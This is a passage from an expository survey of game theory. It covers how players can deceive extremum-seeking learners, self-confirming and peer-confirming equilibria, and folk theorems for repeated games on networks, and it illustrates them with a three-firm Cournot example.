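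The theorem could not have guaranteed this result. Its bound allows for the worst possible sequence of discarded links, and for 96 players it permits only steps smaller than 10⁻³⁰. But the noise made the test easy, because errors with mean 0 partly cancel over time, whereas a selfish robot would push its neighbours' estimates in one direction.

### Evidence from outside the game

Players who see few actions may have other evidence about whom to trust. In the method of Guo and colleagues, each player receives a random signal between 0 and 1 about each neighbour in every round, for example from the physical characteristics of its radio transmissions. The signal averages more than 1/2 for legitimate neighbours and less than 1/2 for malicious ones, so a player can classify its neighbours by collecting enough signals. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, about 230 signals are enough to classify a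 neighbour correctly with 99% probability. If the averages are half as far from 1/2, the player needs four times as many signals. Guo and colleagues show that the time until everyone has classified their neighbours correctly depends mainly on the pair that is hardest to classify, not on the number of players.

This method is designed for malicious players who send arbitrary values but whose actions do not enter anyone's cost function, and the legitimate players look for the equilibrium among themselves. Firm 1, however, sells in the same market as the firms it deceives, so they cannot ignore it. Radio signals might expose an intruder's device, but they would not help detect a genuine firm that sends false figures from its own transmitter.

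*Decentralized online stochastic generalized Nash Equilibrium seeking for multi-cluster games* (2025) assumes that nobody knows how many liars there are or who they are. Its method combines averaging that resists extreme messages with ways of reducing random error. It guarantees that, in expectation, measures of the honest players' regret and constraint violations grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so their averages per round tend to zero. This guarantee is weaker than convergence to an equilibrium.

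### Deception without messages

A player can mislead others even if nobody exchanges estimates. In *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, Tang, Javed and colleagues (2024) study players who learn by varying their actions slightly, as in Krilašević and Grammatico's method, and observing only their own payoffs. Each player varies its action at its own frequency, so the effects of the other players' variations average out.

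A player who knows a victim's frequency can prevent this. The deceiver copies the victim's variation into its own action, multiplied by a factor δ. The victim then attributes the combined effect to its own action, and the slope it learns is

∂Jᵥ/∂xᵥ + δ · ∂Jᵥ/∂x_d,

where v is the victim and d is the deceiver. The deceiver still learns its own slope correctly.

Suppose the three firms learn in this way and are at (3, 3, 3). If firm 2 tries 3.1 and then 2.9, it earns 8.99 both times and has no reason to change its output. Now suppose firm 1 copies these changes, so δ = 1. When both firms make 3.1, the price is 2.8 and firm 2 earns 8.68. When both make 2.9, the price is 3.2 and firm 2 earns 9.28. Firm 2 concludes that it should cut its output. If firm 1 copies both rivals' changes, the outputs settle at (4, 2, 2) and firm 1 earns 16, the same profit it got by claiming to make 6.

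In Tang and colleagues' main example, two companies set prices. Customers buy 100 units in total and prefer company 1's product, and each unit costs 30 to make. At the equilibrium, the prices are about 43 and 37, and the companies' profits are 889 and 222. Company 2 then adjusts δ until its profit reaches a target of 1,000. This leads company 1 to overestimate its sales and raise its price to about 58. Company 2 charges about 44, and company 1's profit falls to about 828.

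The victim can also gain. With δ = 0.5, the prices are 50 and 40, and the companies earn 1,000 and 500, so both gain at their customers' expense. When the companies deceive each other, they can reach targets of 1,200 and 1,800.

In this model, company 2 can reach any profit, but to earn more than 2,000 it would have to sell more than the 100 units that customers buy, which would leave company 1 with negative sales. Tang and colleagues also prove convergence only for players who start near the new resting point. In other games, an overly ambitious target can make play unstable.

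Deception has no effect on where play settles if, at the equilibrium, a small change in the deceiver's action would leave the victim's cost unchanged. Two games with the same equilibrium can therefore differ in how vulnerable they are to deception. For example, adding a term to firm 2's cost that depends only on firm 1's output would never change firm 2's best response, but it would change what firm 2 learns when firm 1 copies firm 2's variations.

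### What the deceiver has to know

In the 2024 paper, all players use waves of the same size, so the deceiver needs to know only the frequency and rough timing of the victim's wave. If players choose waves of different sizes, the deceiver must also know the size of the victim's wave, as *Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025) points out. In that paper's simulation of three competing firms, firm 1 deceived firm 3 into charging much more and raised its own profit from about 951 to its target of 1,200.

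Random variation is harder to copy because the deceiver cannot predict it. Tang, Krstic and Poveda (2025), in *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic Payoffs*, show that deception still works if the deceiver can measure the victim's variation as it happens and knows how the victim turns the random signal into changes in its action.

Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026), in *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, reduce the requirement much further, to a signal that is correlated with the victim's current variation, even if noisy and sometimes missing. They tested this on two players who divide their demand between two shared resources. The deceiver intercepted a noisy signal in about three of every four rounds, and its long-run cost fell from about −8.1 to −9.3. The effect weakens in proportion to the share of signals missed. The deceiver can compensate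 by responding more strongly to the signals it receives, but too strong a response removes the guarantee that play converges.

*Non-Holonomic Gradient Play* (Abdelgalil, Krstic and Poveda, 2026) extends this kind of deception to players such as wheeled robots and spacecraft, which can move only in certain directions at any moment. Here too, the deceiver changes only its own control signals and doesn't tamper with anyone else's measurements or actions.

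The victim can protect itself by breaking the correlation. Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda simulated three ways to do this. The victim can draw a new random variation after the old one has leaked, or privately reverse the variation's sign with probability 1/2. The third way is a delay, so that the deceiver has only the previous round's signal. In all three cases, play returned to near the true equilibrium.

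## Stable play when beliefs about unseen players may be wrong

Suppose players exchange no messages. Each player sees only some result of play, such as its own profit or its neighbours' actions, and repeats its action as long as nothing it sees contradicts its beliefs. Play can then settle down even if those beliefs are wrong.

Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, studied this possibility in games where moves follow one another. Each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are right about everything that happens in the course of play, but they may be wrong about situations that never arise. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2025), in *Game Theory*, give a version for players who act once per round and at the same time. Let fᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) stand for what player i observes after a round, and let its belief μᵢ be a probability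 distribution over the others' actions. Actions x⋆ and beliefs μᵢ form a self-confirming equilibrium if, for every player i:

1. xᵢ⋆ minimises player i's expected cost under μᵢ.
2. μᵢ gives probability 1 to the set of all x₋ᵢ for which fᵢ(xᵢ⋆, x₋ᵢ) = fᵢ(xᵢ⋆, x₋ᵢ⋆).

The second condition requires player i to see exactly what it expected to see. This condition includes the player's own action because what a player learns can depend on what it does.

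Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, whatever the players observe. If the players have correct beliefs about each other's equilibrium actions, their own actions are best responses to those beliefs, and nothing they observe can contradict them. Any game with a Nash equilibrium therefore also has a self-confirming equilibrium.

There may be many other self-confirming outcomes. If the three firms see nothing after each round, any output from 0 to 6 is a best response to some belief about the rivals' total. Every combination of these outputs is therefore self-confirming, including (6, 6, 6), where each firm loses 36. If firms 1 and 2 see only each other and firm 3 sees nobody, the firms can produce (4, 4, 3) indefinitely, as in the earlier example where firms 1 and 2 believed that firm 3 produced nothing.

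Restoring the link between firms 2 and 3 does not solve the problem if the firms only watch their neighbours and pass nothing on. At (2, 4, 2), firm 2 sees both rivals and plays its best response. Each end firm sees firm 2 make 4 and wrongly believes the other end firm also makes 4, so it makes 2. Firm 2 could also produce this outcome by lying.

### When feedback leaves only Nash equilibria

If the firms see the market price, they learn at once that their beliefs at (4, 4, 3) are wrong, because the price is lower than any of them expected. Each firm can then work out its rivals' total output and respond to it.

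In a self-confirming equilibrium where firms see the price, each firm's belief must predict that price, so the firm must be right about its rivals' total output. That total is all it needs to know to choose its own output. Each firm's output is therefore a best response to what the others actually produce, so the only such equilibrium is (3, 3, 3).

Battigalli and colleagues give two conditions that together ensure, in any game, that a player whose belief is confirmed chooses the action that is actually best for it. "Observed payoffs" means that a player can work out its own payoff from what it sees. "Own-action independence" means that a player would learn the same about the others from any reasonable action, that is, any action that is a best response to some belief. A confirmed belief allows only those actions of the others that the player cannot tell apart from what they actually did.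 By own-action independence, the player could not have told them apart by taking another reasonable action either. Because the player observes its payoff, each reasonable action must then earn the same against all of them. The player therefore predicts correctly what every reasonable action would earn, so the action it believes is best is the best.

The price meets both conditions, but a firm's own revenue meets only the first. A firm that sells something can work out the price from its revenue, but a firm that sells nothing has zero revenue whatever its rivals do. So if each of the three firms sees only its own revenue, (0, 4, 4) is self-confirming. Firm 1 stays out because it believes that its rivals produce 12 or more in total. They actually produce 8, so firm 1 could earn 4 by producing 2.

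The assumption that players observe their own payoffs can also fail. A player that cares about other people's incomes but sees only its own doesn't know its payoff. The assumption also fails under partial-decision information as Bianchi defines it, because players there cannot measure their own costs. When players move in turn, even a full record of every move may not be enough to correct wrong beliefs, since nobody sees how the others would have responded to a move that no one made.

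### Learning from one's own payoff on a network

*Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games* studies players who observe only their own payoffs. The running example is a platform such as Twitter. User i chooses an activity level aᵢ ≥ 0 and receives

uᵢ = αᵢaᵢ − ½aᵢ² + aᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼaⱼ.

Here αᵢ is the activity level that user i would choose in isolation, and zᵢⱼ measures how user j's activity affects user i. zᵢⱼ is positive if j's attention is welcome and negative if it is not. User i's best response is αᵢ + sᵢ, or 0 if that sum is negative.

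An active user can rearrange the formula to find

sᵢ = uᵢ/aᵢ − αᵢ + ½aᵢ.

An active user learns the combined effect of its neighbours exactly, though it may be wrong about who they are and what each of them does. An inactive user receives 0 whatever sᵢ is, so it learns nothing. If it believes sᵢ is below −αᵢ, it stays out, and while it stays out it cannot discover that this belief is wrong. The paper calls this an inactivity trap.

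This gives a simple description of all the self-confirming equilibria. Some players stay out because of beliefs that they never test, and the rest play a Nash equilibrium among themselves. The three firms fit the model, since half of a firm's profit has the form above with αᵢ = 6 and every zᵢⱼ = −½. When they observe only their own profit, they have eight self-confirming equilibria:

- All three firms produce, at (3, 3, 3).
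- Two firms make 4 each and the third stays out, which can happen in three ways.
- One firm makes the monopoly output of 6, which can also happen in three ways.
- Nobody produces anything.

If all the effects between players are positive, a player who drops out because of false pessimism makes activity less attractive for its neighbours, so nobody is more active than in the Nash equilibrium. If effects are negative, a player's exit can make others more active, as when two firms raise their output from 3 to 4 because the third has left.

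### Where the learning leads

In the paper's learning process, each player starts with a belief about sᵢ and plays a best response to it. An active player then replaces its belief with the value it just inferred, while an inactive player keeps its belief. If the actions converge, they converge to a self-confirming equilibrium.

Stable play need not be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose each of the three firms initially believes it is alone in the market. Each produces 6 units, the price is −6, and each loses 36. Every firm infers that its rivals produce 12 units in total, to which the best response is to produce nothing. All three stop producing and never start again, although any one of them could now earn 36.

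The process may also fail to converge. If the firms at (4, 4, 3) begin to observe their profits, they move to (2.5, 2.5, 2) and then to (3.75, 3.75, 3.5). Total output keeps alternating between 11 and 7. The firms overshoot because each responds fully to last round's total while the others do the same. If each firm moved only halfway to its best response, the outputs would converge to (3, 3, 3).

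The paper shows that play returns to an equilibrium after a small change in beliefs if every eigenvalue of the matrix of effects zᵢⱼ among the active players has absolute value below 1 and the inactive players are firmly convinced that they should stay out. The largest absolute value is 1 with all three firms active and ½ with two active. Under this learning rule, firms can therefore return to (4, 4, 0) after a small disturbance, provided firm 3 believes that its rivals make more than 12, but they may not return to the Nash equilibrium.

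In the paper's example, four players have αᵢ = 0.1 and affect one another by 0.2 or −0.2 per link. The game has one Nash equilibrium and 16 self-confirming ones. From one set of starting beliefs, the players reach the Nash equilibrium. From another, all four are active at first, but player 3 soon becomes inactive permanently and the other three settle without it. An earlier version of *Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games* also gives a case where every link has an effect of −0.6. That game has three Nash equilibria and 13 self-confirming ones, because some groups of players cannot all remain active together.

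The trap depends on the assumption that players care only about the current round. A firm that looked ahead could occasionally sell a very small quantity and work out the price from what it earned, at almost no cost. The model therefore fits people who have lost interest better than firms with money at stake. It also suggests a reason for platforms to email inactive users about what they are missing, since good news may bring some back.

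People in the same position can get stuck on different beliefs. Battigalli and colleagues describe two large populations whose members meet at random and see only their own payoffs. Each person can play safe or take a risk. Playing safe pays 2 in population 1 and 1 in population 2. In both populations, the risk pays 3 if the person from the other population plays safe and 0 otherwise.

Suppose half of population 1 and three quarters of population 2 play safe. The risk-takers learn the true frequencies, find that they earn 2.25 and 1.5 on average, and keep taking the risk. Those who play safe learn nothing and may go on believing that taking the risk earns less than it does, so these shares can persist. In the Nash equilibrium where both populations are split, only a third of population 1 and two thirds of population 2 play safe.

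### When active players misread their payoffs

Active players learn sᵢ exactly only if nothing else affects their payoff. *Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games* also considers a benefit that every player gets, active or not, equal to γ times the total activity of all the others. Each player then observes only their payoff, which depends on two unknowns. A player who overestimates their neighbours' effect and underestimates the general benefit by an offsetting amount gets exactly the payoff they expected.

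Such errors can reinforce each other. A player who overestimates its neighbours' share of the benefit becomes more active, which raises the general benefit for everyone else. The others attribute part of that rise to their own neighbours and become more active too. In an example with three players on a line, the Nash activity levels are 0.13 at the ends and 0.15 in the middle. When the players greatly overestimate their neighbours' share, activity settles at about 1.6 at the ends and 1.7 in the middle.

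A platform that profits from activity therefore has a reason to make users feel more popular than they are. Users may also gain from this overestimate, because in the Nash equilibrium each user ignores the benefit their activity brings to others and so does too little. But if the overestimate is too large, activity can rise to its upper limit, which is more than is good for the users.

### Correct beliefs about neighbours

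A player may know its neighbours well enough to predict them without any feedback. Lipnowski and Sadler (2019), in *Peer-Confirming Equilibrium*, add a network to the game and assume that linked players have correct beliefs about each other's strategies. They also assume common belief that every player is rational and predicts its neighbours correctly, meaning that all players believe this, all believe that all believe it, and so on. Players can therefore reason about strangers they cannot observe.

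Suppose that only firms 1 and 2 are linked, nobody sees the price, and all three firms know one another's costs. No rational firm makes more than 6. Firms 1 and 2 predict each other correctly and expect firm 3 to make between 0 and 6, so together they make between 4 and 8. Firm 3 can work this out, so it makes between 2 and 4. Firms 1 and 2 can follow the same reasoning, which narrows their total to between 5⅓ and 6⅔ and firm 3's output to between 2⅔ and 3⅓. Each round of reasoning cuts the ranges to a third of their width, and repeating it rules out everything except (3, 3, 3). The outputs (4, 4, 3) are therefore not a peer-confirming equilibrium, because firms 1 and 2 would have to believe that firm 3 makes nothing.

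Without the link, the reasoning stops at the first step. Each firm knows that its two rivals make at most 12 together, so any output from 0 to 6 remains possible. Adding the single link leaves only one possible outcome, which determines even the output of firm 3, which has no links.

Lipnowski and Sadler show that in games with simultaneous moves, adding links never enlarges the set of outcomes, because a new link requires two more beliefs to be correct and relaxes no other requirement. In games that unfold over time, an extra link can shrink or enlarge the set. A well-connected player's moves can help poorly connected players coordinate, so the effect of a link depends on what others can infer from the moves they see. Lipnowski and Sadler apply the concept to public goods and to protests and coups, where people willing to act together may fail to do so because they misjudge strangers.

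### A game that separates the concepts

Two friends want to meet but have not agreed on a place. Each can go to the café, go to the park or stay at home. If they meet in either place, both get 4. If they don't meet, player 1 gets 0 for going out and 1 for staying at home, while player 2, who enjoys being out, gets 2 for going out and 0 for staying at home.

Player 2 never has a reason to stay at home. Player 1 has a reason to stay at home only if it thinks player 2 will probably do so too. If player 1 is sure that player 2 will go out, it must give at least one of the two places a probability of at least ½, and going there has an expected payoff of at least 2. The table shows the possible outcomes when neither player randomises, with player 1's choice first.

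| Concept | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | (café, café), (park, park) |
| Peer-confirming equilibrium, no link | (café, café), (park, park), (café, park), (park, café) |
| Peer-confirming equilibrium, linked | (café, café), (park, park) |
| Self-confirming equilibrium, own payoff observed | (café, café), (park, park), (home, café), (home, park) |

Without a link, each player knows that the other will go out but may guess the wrong place, so (café, park) is peer-confirming. It is not self-confirming, because player 1 gets 0, learns that player 2 is not at the café, and has a reason to change its plan.

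The outcome (home, café) is self-confirming because player 1 gets a payoff of 1 at home whatever player 2 does, and so never sees evidence against its false belief that player 2 also stays at home. Player 2, who correctly believes that player 1 is at home, has no reason to prefer the park. The outcome is not peer-confirming, because player 1 would have to believe that player 2 acts against its own interest.

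So neither concept is simply a weaker version of the other. Self-confirming equilibrium suits habits that people have had time to test against experience, while peer-confirming equilibrium suits a one-time event, such as a protest, where people know their friends and have to reason about everyone else.

### Judging strangers by their group

People may also predict how strangers will act from group averages. Weber (2026), in *Coarse Agents and Intergroup Phenomena*, considers two groups whose members play in pairs. Each player knows who their partner is and which characteristics affect the payoffs. Players correctly predict partners from their own group, as in peer-confirming equilibrium, but expect a partner from the other group to behave like that group's average member. In equilibrium, this expected average must match the group's actual average behaviour, including that of members paired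 within their own group. Weber proves that such an equilibrium exists when the number of actions is finite. It is the same as a Nash equilibrium if all pairs are within groups.

Suppose two groups have three members each, and each member is paired with the member of equal rank in the other group. The top two gain by investing whatever their partners do. The middle two invest if they think their partner will invest with a probability above 0.3, and the bottom two need a probability above 0.6. In a Nash equilibrium, the middle pair may both invest or both abstain, and so may the bottom pair, which gives four equilibria without randomisation. If players' beliefs are only about group averages, there is one equilibrium, in which everyone invests. The top pair invests, so the share investing in each group is at least a third. This is above 0.3, so the middle pair invests too. The share is then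 at least two thirds, which is above 0.6, so the bottom pair also invests.

Coarse beliefs therefore need not make play harder to predict. Self-confirming equilibrium would give a less definite prediction here, because a player who hears that a third of the other group invests may believe, perhaps correctly, that its own partner does not. Weber rules out this belief by requiring the player to apply the group's frequency to its partner. That yields a sharper prediction, but only if people judge individuals this way.

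### Whether these concepts predict too little

A theory that allows any outputs from 0 to 6 is of little use for predicting what three firms will do. Observing profits narrows the possibilities, but the number of equilibria can still be huge. If each of 100 players may or may not be in an inactivity trap, there can be 2¹⁰⁰ (more than 10³⁰) self-confirming equilibria, and almost any pattern of activity would be consistent with the theory.

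The main reply is that the range of outcomes reflects what the players know. Anyone who predicts (3, 3, 3) for firms that see nothing would have to explain how those firms came to have correct beliefs. *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler, 2020) makes a similar case for very large populations, such as commuters who choose between bridges. It argues that people in such a crowd don't fully understand their surroundings, so it is more plausible that their beliefs fit what they observe than that they can work out what everyone will do. The paper also proves that even games with infinitely many players, which may have no exact Nash equilibrium, have equilibria in which beliefs fit the evidence to within any chosen margin.

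The concept also predicts how play depends on what players see. Among the three firms, the number of possible outcomes falls from infinitely many to eight when each firm sees its own profit, and to one when all of them see the price. An experimenter could test this by varying what players see. Nash equilibrium predicts that this would not change play in these games.

Assuming that players reason about one another also narrows the range. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015), in *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium*, study players who observe only part of what happens but know that everyone is rational, so they can draw conclusions about play they cannot see. At (2, 4, 2), for example, firm 1 sees that firm 2 makes 4. If firm 1 knows firm 2's costs and knows that firm 2 sees both rivals, it can calculate that 4 is firm 2's best response only if firms 1 and 3 make 4 in total. Firm 1 makes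 2 itself, so firm 3 must also make 2, and firm 1's belief that firm 3 makes 4 must be wrong.

This calculation requires firm 1 to know firm 2's costs, and so does the reasoning behind peer-confirming equilibrium. Under partial-decision information, players know only their own costs. If firm 2 received a subsidy of 2 per unit, an output of 4 would be its best response to a rival total of 6, and firm 1's belief that firm 3 makes 4 would fit everything firm 1 sees. Players who know neither one another's costs nor all the actions cannot deduce the actions they don't see, so the wider set of self-confirming equilibria is the more realistic prediction.

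## Repeated play when only neighbours see a deviation

If the three firms compete repeatedly and care about later profits, each can make its output depend on what its rivals did before. A strategy is then a plan that gives an output for every history the firm might see, so what each firm sees now affects which outcomes are equilibria.

The outputs (2, 2, 2) pay each firm 12. Suppose that the firms see every output, and that each plans to make 2 until someone makes a different quantity, and 3 in every round after that. A firm that switches to 4 then earns 16 once and 9 in every later round. The discount factor δ is what a profit of 1 in the next round is worth to a firm now. Switching gains the firm 4 now and loses it 3 in every later round. Those losses are worth 3δ/(1 − δ) now, so the firms keep to (2, 2, 2) if δ is at least 4/7. If they saw nothing, not even the price, no firm could respond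 to a switch, and (2, 2, 2) would not be an equilibrium outcome for any δ.

### The folk theorem and its premise

The folk theorem states that when players see every action and care only about their long-run average payoff, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. A combination of payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it on average through some sequence of actions. It is individually rational if each player gets at least their minmax level, the most that player can secure when all the others try to keep that player's payoff low. Renault and Tomala (2011), in *General properties of long-run supergames*, quote Robert Aumann's remark that the profession knew the result for 15 or 20 years before anyone published it, and that its authorship is obscure.

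The theorem concerns games with finitely many actions, so let the firms choose whole-number outputs from 0 to 12. A firm can always earn 0 by producing nothing, and it cannot earn more if its two rivals make 6 each, so its minmax level is 0. The three firms together earn at most 36 per round. They can divide the 36 in any proportions by taking turns as a monopolist, so the equilibrium outcomes include 12 for each firm, as well as 34 for firm 1 and 1 for each of the others.

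In the proof, the players agree on a sequence of actions that gives the desired average payoffs, and if someone leaves it, all the others hold that player to its minmax level forever. This requires every player to learn at once that someone deviated and who it was. Renault and Tomala point out that some players may miss a deviation that others see, or everyone may notice one without being able to identify the deviator, as when the firms see only the price.

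### A middle firm that keeps quiet

Now suppose the firms on the line 1–2–3 see only their neighbours' outputs. The plan for (2, 2, 2) can still deter a switch. If firm 1 makes 4, firm 2 sees it and makes 3 in the next round. Firm 3 sees only that firm 2 has changed its output, and makes 3 from the third round on. Firm 1 earns 16, then 12, then 9 in every later round. Because the punishment arrives more slowly, δ must be at least 2/3 instead of 4/7.

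Nash equilibrium requires only that no firm gains by being the first to deviate, not that firm 2 would choose to carry out the punishment. Once firm 1 has deviated and firm 2 expects it to make 3 from then on, firm 2 earns 12 in the next round if it also makes 3, and 9 in every later round. If firm 2 keeps making 2, firm 3 sees no deviation and also stays at 2, so firm 2 earns 10 in every round. For any δ above 2/3, firm 2 does better by continuing to make 2, and firm 3 never learns of the deviation.

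Sequential equilibrium and perfect Bayesian equilibrium are stricter concepts that rule out threats of this kind. They require each player's plan to be optimal after every history the player might see, given reasonable beliefs about what the player has not seen. According to Nava, the same difficulty is a key concern of research on these games, where a threat can be so strong that players keep cooperating even after they see a deviation.

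### A middle player who frames another

The firms' plan works without identifying who deviated because the same punishment applies to everyone. In other games the punishment has to target one player, and a player positioned between the others can then direct it at the wrong one.

Suppose three traders, also on the line 1–2–3, play a different game. Trader 3 owns the marketplace, and in each round it may shut out trader 1, trader 2 or neither. Traders 1 and 2 earn 2 each when both are open. If trader 3 shuts one of them out, the customers go to the other, who then earns 4. Trader 1 can also cheat, which earns it 1 more in each round it is open, at trader 3's expense. Only trader 2 sees whether trader 1 cheats, and trader 3 can learn of it only from trader 2.

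If trader 3 saw everything, it could keep trader 1 honest by threatening to shut it out for good. On the line, however, trader 2 can falsely report cheating by behaving exactly as it would if trader 1 were cheating. Trader 3 cannot tell this from a true report, so it must respond to both in the same way. Whatever trader 3 does, traders 1 and 2 together earn 4 per round from their customers. To deter a false report, trader 3 must leave trader 2 with no more than 2 on average. Trader 1 then gets at least 2 from its customers, plus the gain from cheating if it really is cheating. No response deters both false reports and cheating, so honest trade with both traders open is not an equilibrium outcome, however patient the traders are.

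### Two routes for the news

Renault and Tomala's *Repeated proximity games* gives the condition that rules out this manipulation. When players see some of the others' moves but have no separate channel for messages, the folk theorem holds for every payoff function if and only if the observation graph is 2-connected, meaning that it stays connected after the removal of any one player. The working-paper version describes this condition as no player being "essential for communication".

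Renault and Tomala (2007) explain in *Probabilistic reliability and privacy of communication using multicast in general neighbor networks* that a deviator's neighbours signal to the others through their actions, until every innocent player knows for certain who deviated. An agreed sequence of actions stands for each player's name. If the agreement normally prescribes action A, the sequences BAA, BAB, BBA and BBB could stand for four players, with the first B marking the start of a signal. Signalling may lower the players' payoffs in the rounds it takes up, but the theorem assumes that players care only about their long-run average payoffs, which no finite number of rounds can change.

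On the ring 1–2–3–4–1, player 3 sees players 2 and 4 but not player 1. If player 1 deviates, players 2 and 4 both see it and both signal player 1's name. If player 2 falsely accuses player 1, player 4 does not repeat the accusation. A Nash equilibrium has to deter only one deviator at a time, so player 3 may assume that at most one player is misbehaving. A real deviation by player 1 would have produced two reports, so player 3 can conclude that player 2 is lying and is the deviator. Player 4, who cannot see player 2, learns of the false accusation from players 1 and 3.

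Benso uses a theorem of Hassler Whitney's that shows why the ring is typical. In a 2-connected graph with at least three players, any two players lie on a common cycle, so news can travel between them by two routes that share no intermediary. Methods for exchanging honest estimates need only one route, so they still work on a line, though slowly.

Laclau (2012) notes in *Local Communication in Repeated Games with Local Monitoring* that with three players, the only 2-connected graph is the triangle, where everyone sees everything. With four, the ring qualifies, as does any network that adds links to it. The theorem covers all payoff functions at once, so without 2-connectedness the folk theorem fails for some games, such as the traders', but may still hold for others. In the firms' market, for example, firm 2 alone can hold firm 1 to zero profit by making 12.

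### Messages between neighbours

The argument about the lone accuser fails if a second player may lie after the first has deviated. Suppose player 1 deviates and player 4 stays silent. Player 3 then hears only from player 2, just as it would if player 2 were framing player 1. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium has to specify what players do after such histories. Laclau solved the problem for four players who can send messages to their neighbours, and Benso (2025) extended the result to any number of players. In both cases the folk theorem again holds if and only if the graph is 2-connected.

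In Benso's method, every message carries a fresh random number that only the sender's neighbours receive. If player 2 falsely accuses player 1, player 1 can send a warning to player 3 through player 4, quoting the number from the accusation. Player 3 sees that it matches the number it got from player 2 and disregards the accusation. To discredit a true report from player 2, player 4 would have to quote a number it has never seen. If no more than one player lies in any round, every player knows who deviated after at most 1 + (m − 3)(2m − 3) rounds, where m is the length of the longest cycle in the network. This is 6 rounds on a ring of four and 120 on a ring of ten.

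The players must also be willing to punish. Two firms that each produce 6 to hold the third firm's profit to zero earn nothing themselves, and either would gain by producing less. The punishment in Benso's strategy therefore lasts only for a limited time, and the punishers receive a bonus afterwards. This requires a technical condition on payoffs so that the players can reward each punisher without rewarding the deviator. It is not yet known which networks can cope with several players deviating at once.

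Public announcements weaken the requirement on the network. In *Communication in repeated games with private monitoring*, Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996) let players publicly announce what they saw their neighbours do. Patient players can then sustain all individually rational payoffs in sequential equilibrium if at least two others observe each player. Two triangles that share one player meet this condition, although removing the shared player would separate them. If players could talk only to their neighbours, the shared player could falsify all news passing between the triangles, but public announcements reach everyone directly.

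Secret keys can also let players in the two triangles identify a deviator. Tomala (2011), in *Fault Reporting in Partially Known Networks and Folk Theorems*, studies players who do not know the whole network. Without keys, they can always identify a deviator if and only if the graph is 2-connected. If they can share authentication keys, which let a receiver check where a message came from, the graph only has to stay connected when any one link is removed. The two triangles meet this condition, but a line does not.

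On a line, players need messages that a middle player cannot forge. Nava reports a 2014 result by Alexander Wolitzky for games in which each pair of neighbours plays separately and players can exchange tokens. Players can pass on only tokens they own, so they cannot make up a token as they could a spoken message. With tokens, players on any connected network can achieve everything they could with public information. With talk alone, this holds for every such game only if the network is 2-connected.

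### When players see only their own payoffs

A player may notice that its payoff has fallen without seeing who caused it. Laclau's *Communication in repeated network games with imperfect monitoring* (2014) considers players whose payoffs depend only on their own and their neighbours' actions. Each player sees only its own payoff, which changes whenever one neighbour deviates. Players can also send messages to everyone. The folk theorem then holds for all such payoff functions if and only if no two players have the same neighbours, not counting each other. The equilibrium concept is again perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

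Suppose player i suspects that its neighbour j or k deviated. A player who is next to j but not to k can tell which one did, because its own payoff changes only if j deviated. That witness might lie, so in Laclau's 2012 version of the paper, deviators confess afterwards. Confessing does not lower their payoff any further, and if only one player misbehaves at a time, the confession exposes a false witness. If j and k have the same neighbours, there is no such witness, so Laclau constructs a game in which punishing one suspect rewards the other, much as in the traders' marketplace.

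This condition differs from 2-connectedness in both directions, as simple networks show.

| Network | 2-connected | Everyone has two observers | No two players have the same other neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of three | No | No | No |
| Line of four | No | No | Yes |
| Ring of four | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ring of five | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two triangles sharing a player | No | Yes | No |
| Four players, all linked | Yes | Yes | No |

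Linking every player to every other is ideal when players see actions, but when they see only their own payoffs, it prevents them from telling who deviated. The line of four players meets the condition because players can send messages to anyone, so those in the middle cannot intercept them. In Laclau (2012), *A folk theorem for repeated games played on a network*, players again see only their own payoffs but can send messages only to their neighbours. A witness must then also be able to reach player i by a path that avoids both suspects. The theorem concerns Nash equilibrium, so it does not require that players find it worthwhile to punish or report a deviation.

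### Cooperation without messages or names

Players can sometimes sustain cooperation with much less information. *Efficiency in repeated games with local interaction and uncertain local monitoring* (Nava and Piccione, 2014) models players who interact only with their neighbours, see only their neighbours' actions and do not know the rest of the network. Each player must choose between cooperating with all its neighbours and defecting against all of them. In each relationship, both players get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + g and the cooperator gets −l.

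Permanent punishment is a poor threat here. Suppose g and l are both 0.5 and one of a player's five neighbours starts to defect for good. If the player ignores this, it earns 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 per round. If it defects in return, it earns 4 × 1.5 = 6 once and then nothing, because the other four retaliate. It prefers to ignore the defector if δ is above about 0.42.

Nava and Piccione therefore use punishments of limited length. Retaliation can still travel round a cycle and come back to a player from the other side, so the player's best response would depend on how many defections the player expects. To avoid this, they assume that a player blames any unexpected defection on the neighbour who committed it and does not expect further ones to arrive from elsewhere. If players are patient enough and believe that any network is possible, there is a sequential equilibrium in which everyone cooperates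 in every round, whatever the network turns out to be. This result covers only the efficient outcome in games with two actions, whereas the folk theorem covers all individually rational payoffs in any finite game.

For players with a given degree of patience, the network does affect how much cooperation is possible. Nava describes a 2013 model by Wolitzky in which each player chooses how much to contribute to a good that benefits everyone. In each round, players see only the contributions of their current neighbours, and the links may change between rounds. Wolitzky finds the most that players can contribute in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, whatever they know about who observed whom. They reach this maximum when each player contributes a fixed amount until they see someone fall short, then stops for ever. If the network is fixed, adding links raises every player's maximum contribution,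 because more players learn of a deviation sooner. Similarly, in the example of the firms, a link between firms 1 and 3 lowers the required δ from 2/3 to 4/7.

The concern that the middle firm may not punish a deviation does not arise in Wolitzky's model, because contributions can vary continuously. At the highest sustainable contributions, players are indifferent between contributing and shirking. Contributing becomes no more attractive once someone has shirked, so they are willing to shirk in response. The three firms are in the same position when δ is exactly 2/3, because firm 1 is then indifferent about switching and firm 2 is indifferent about punishing.

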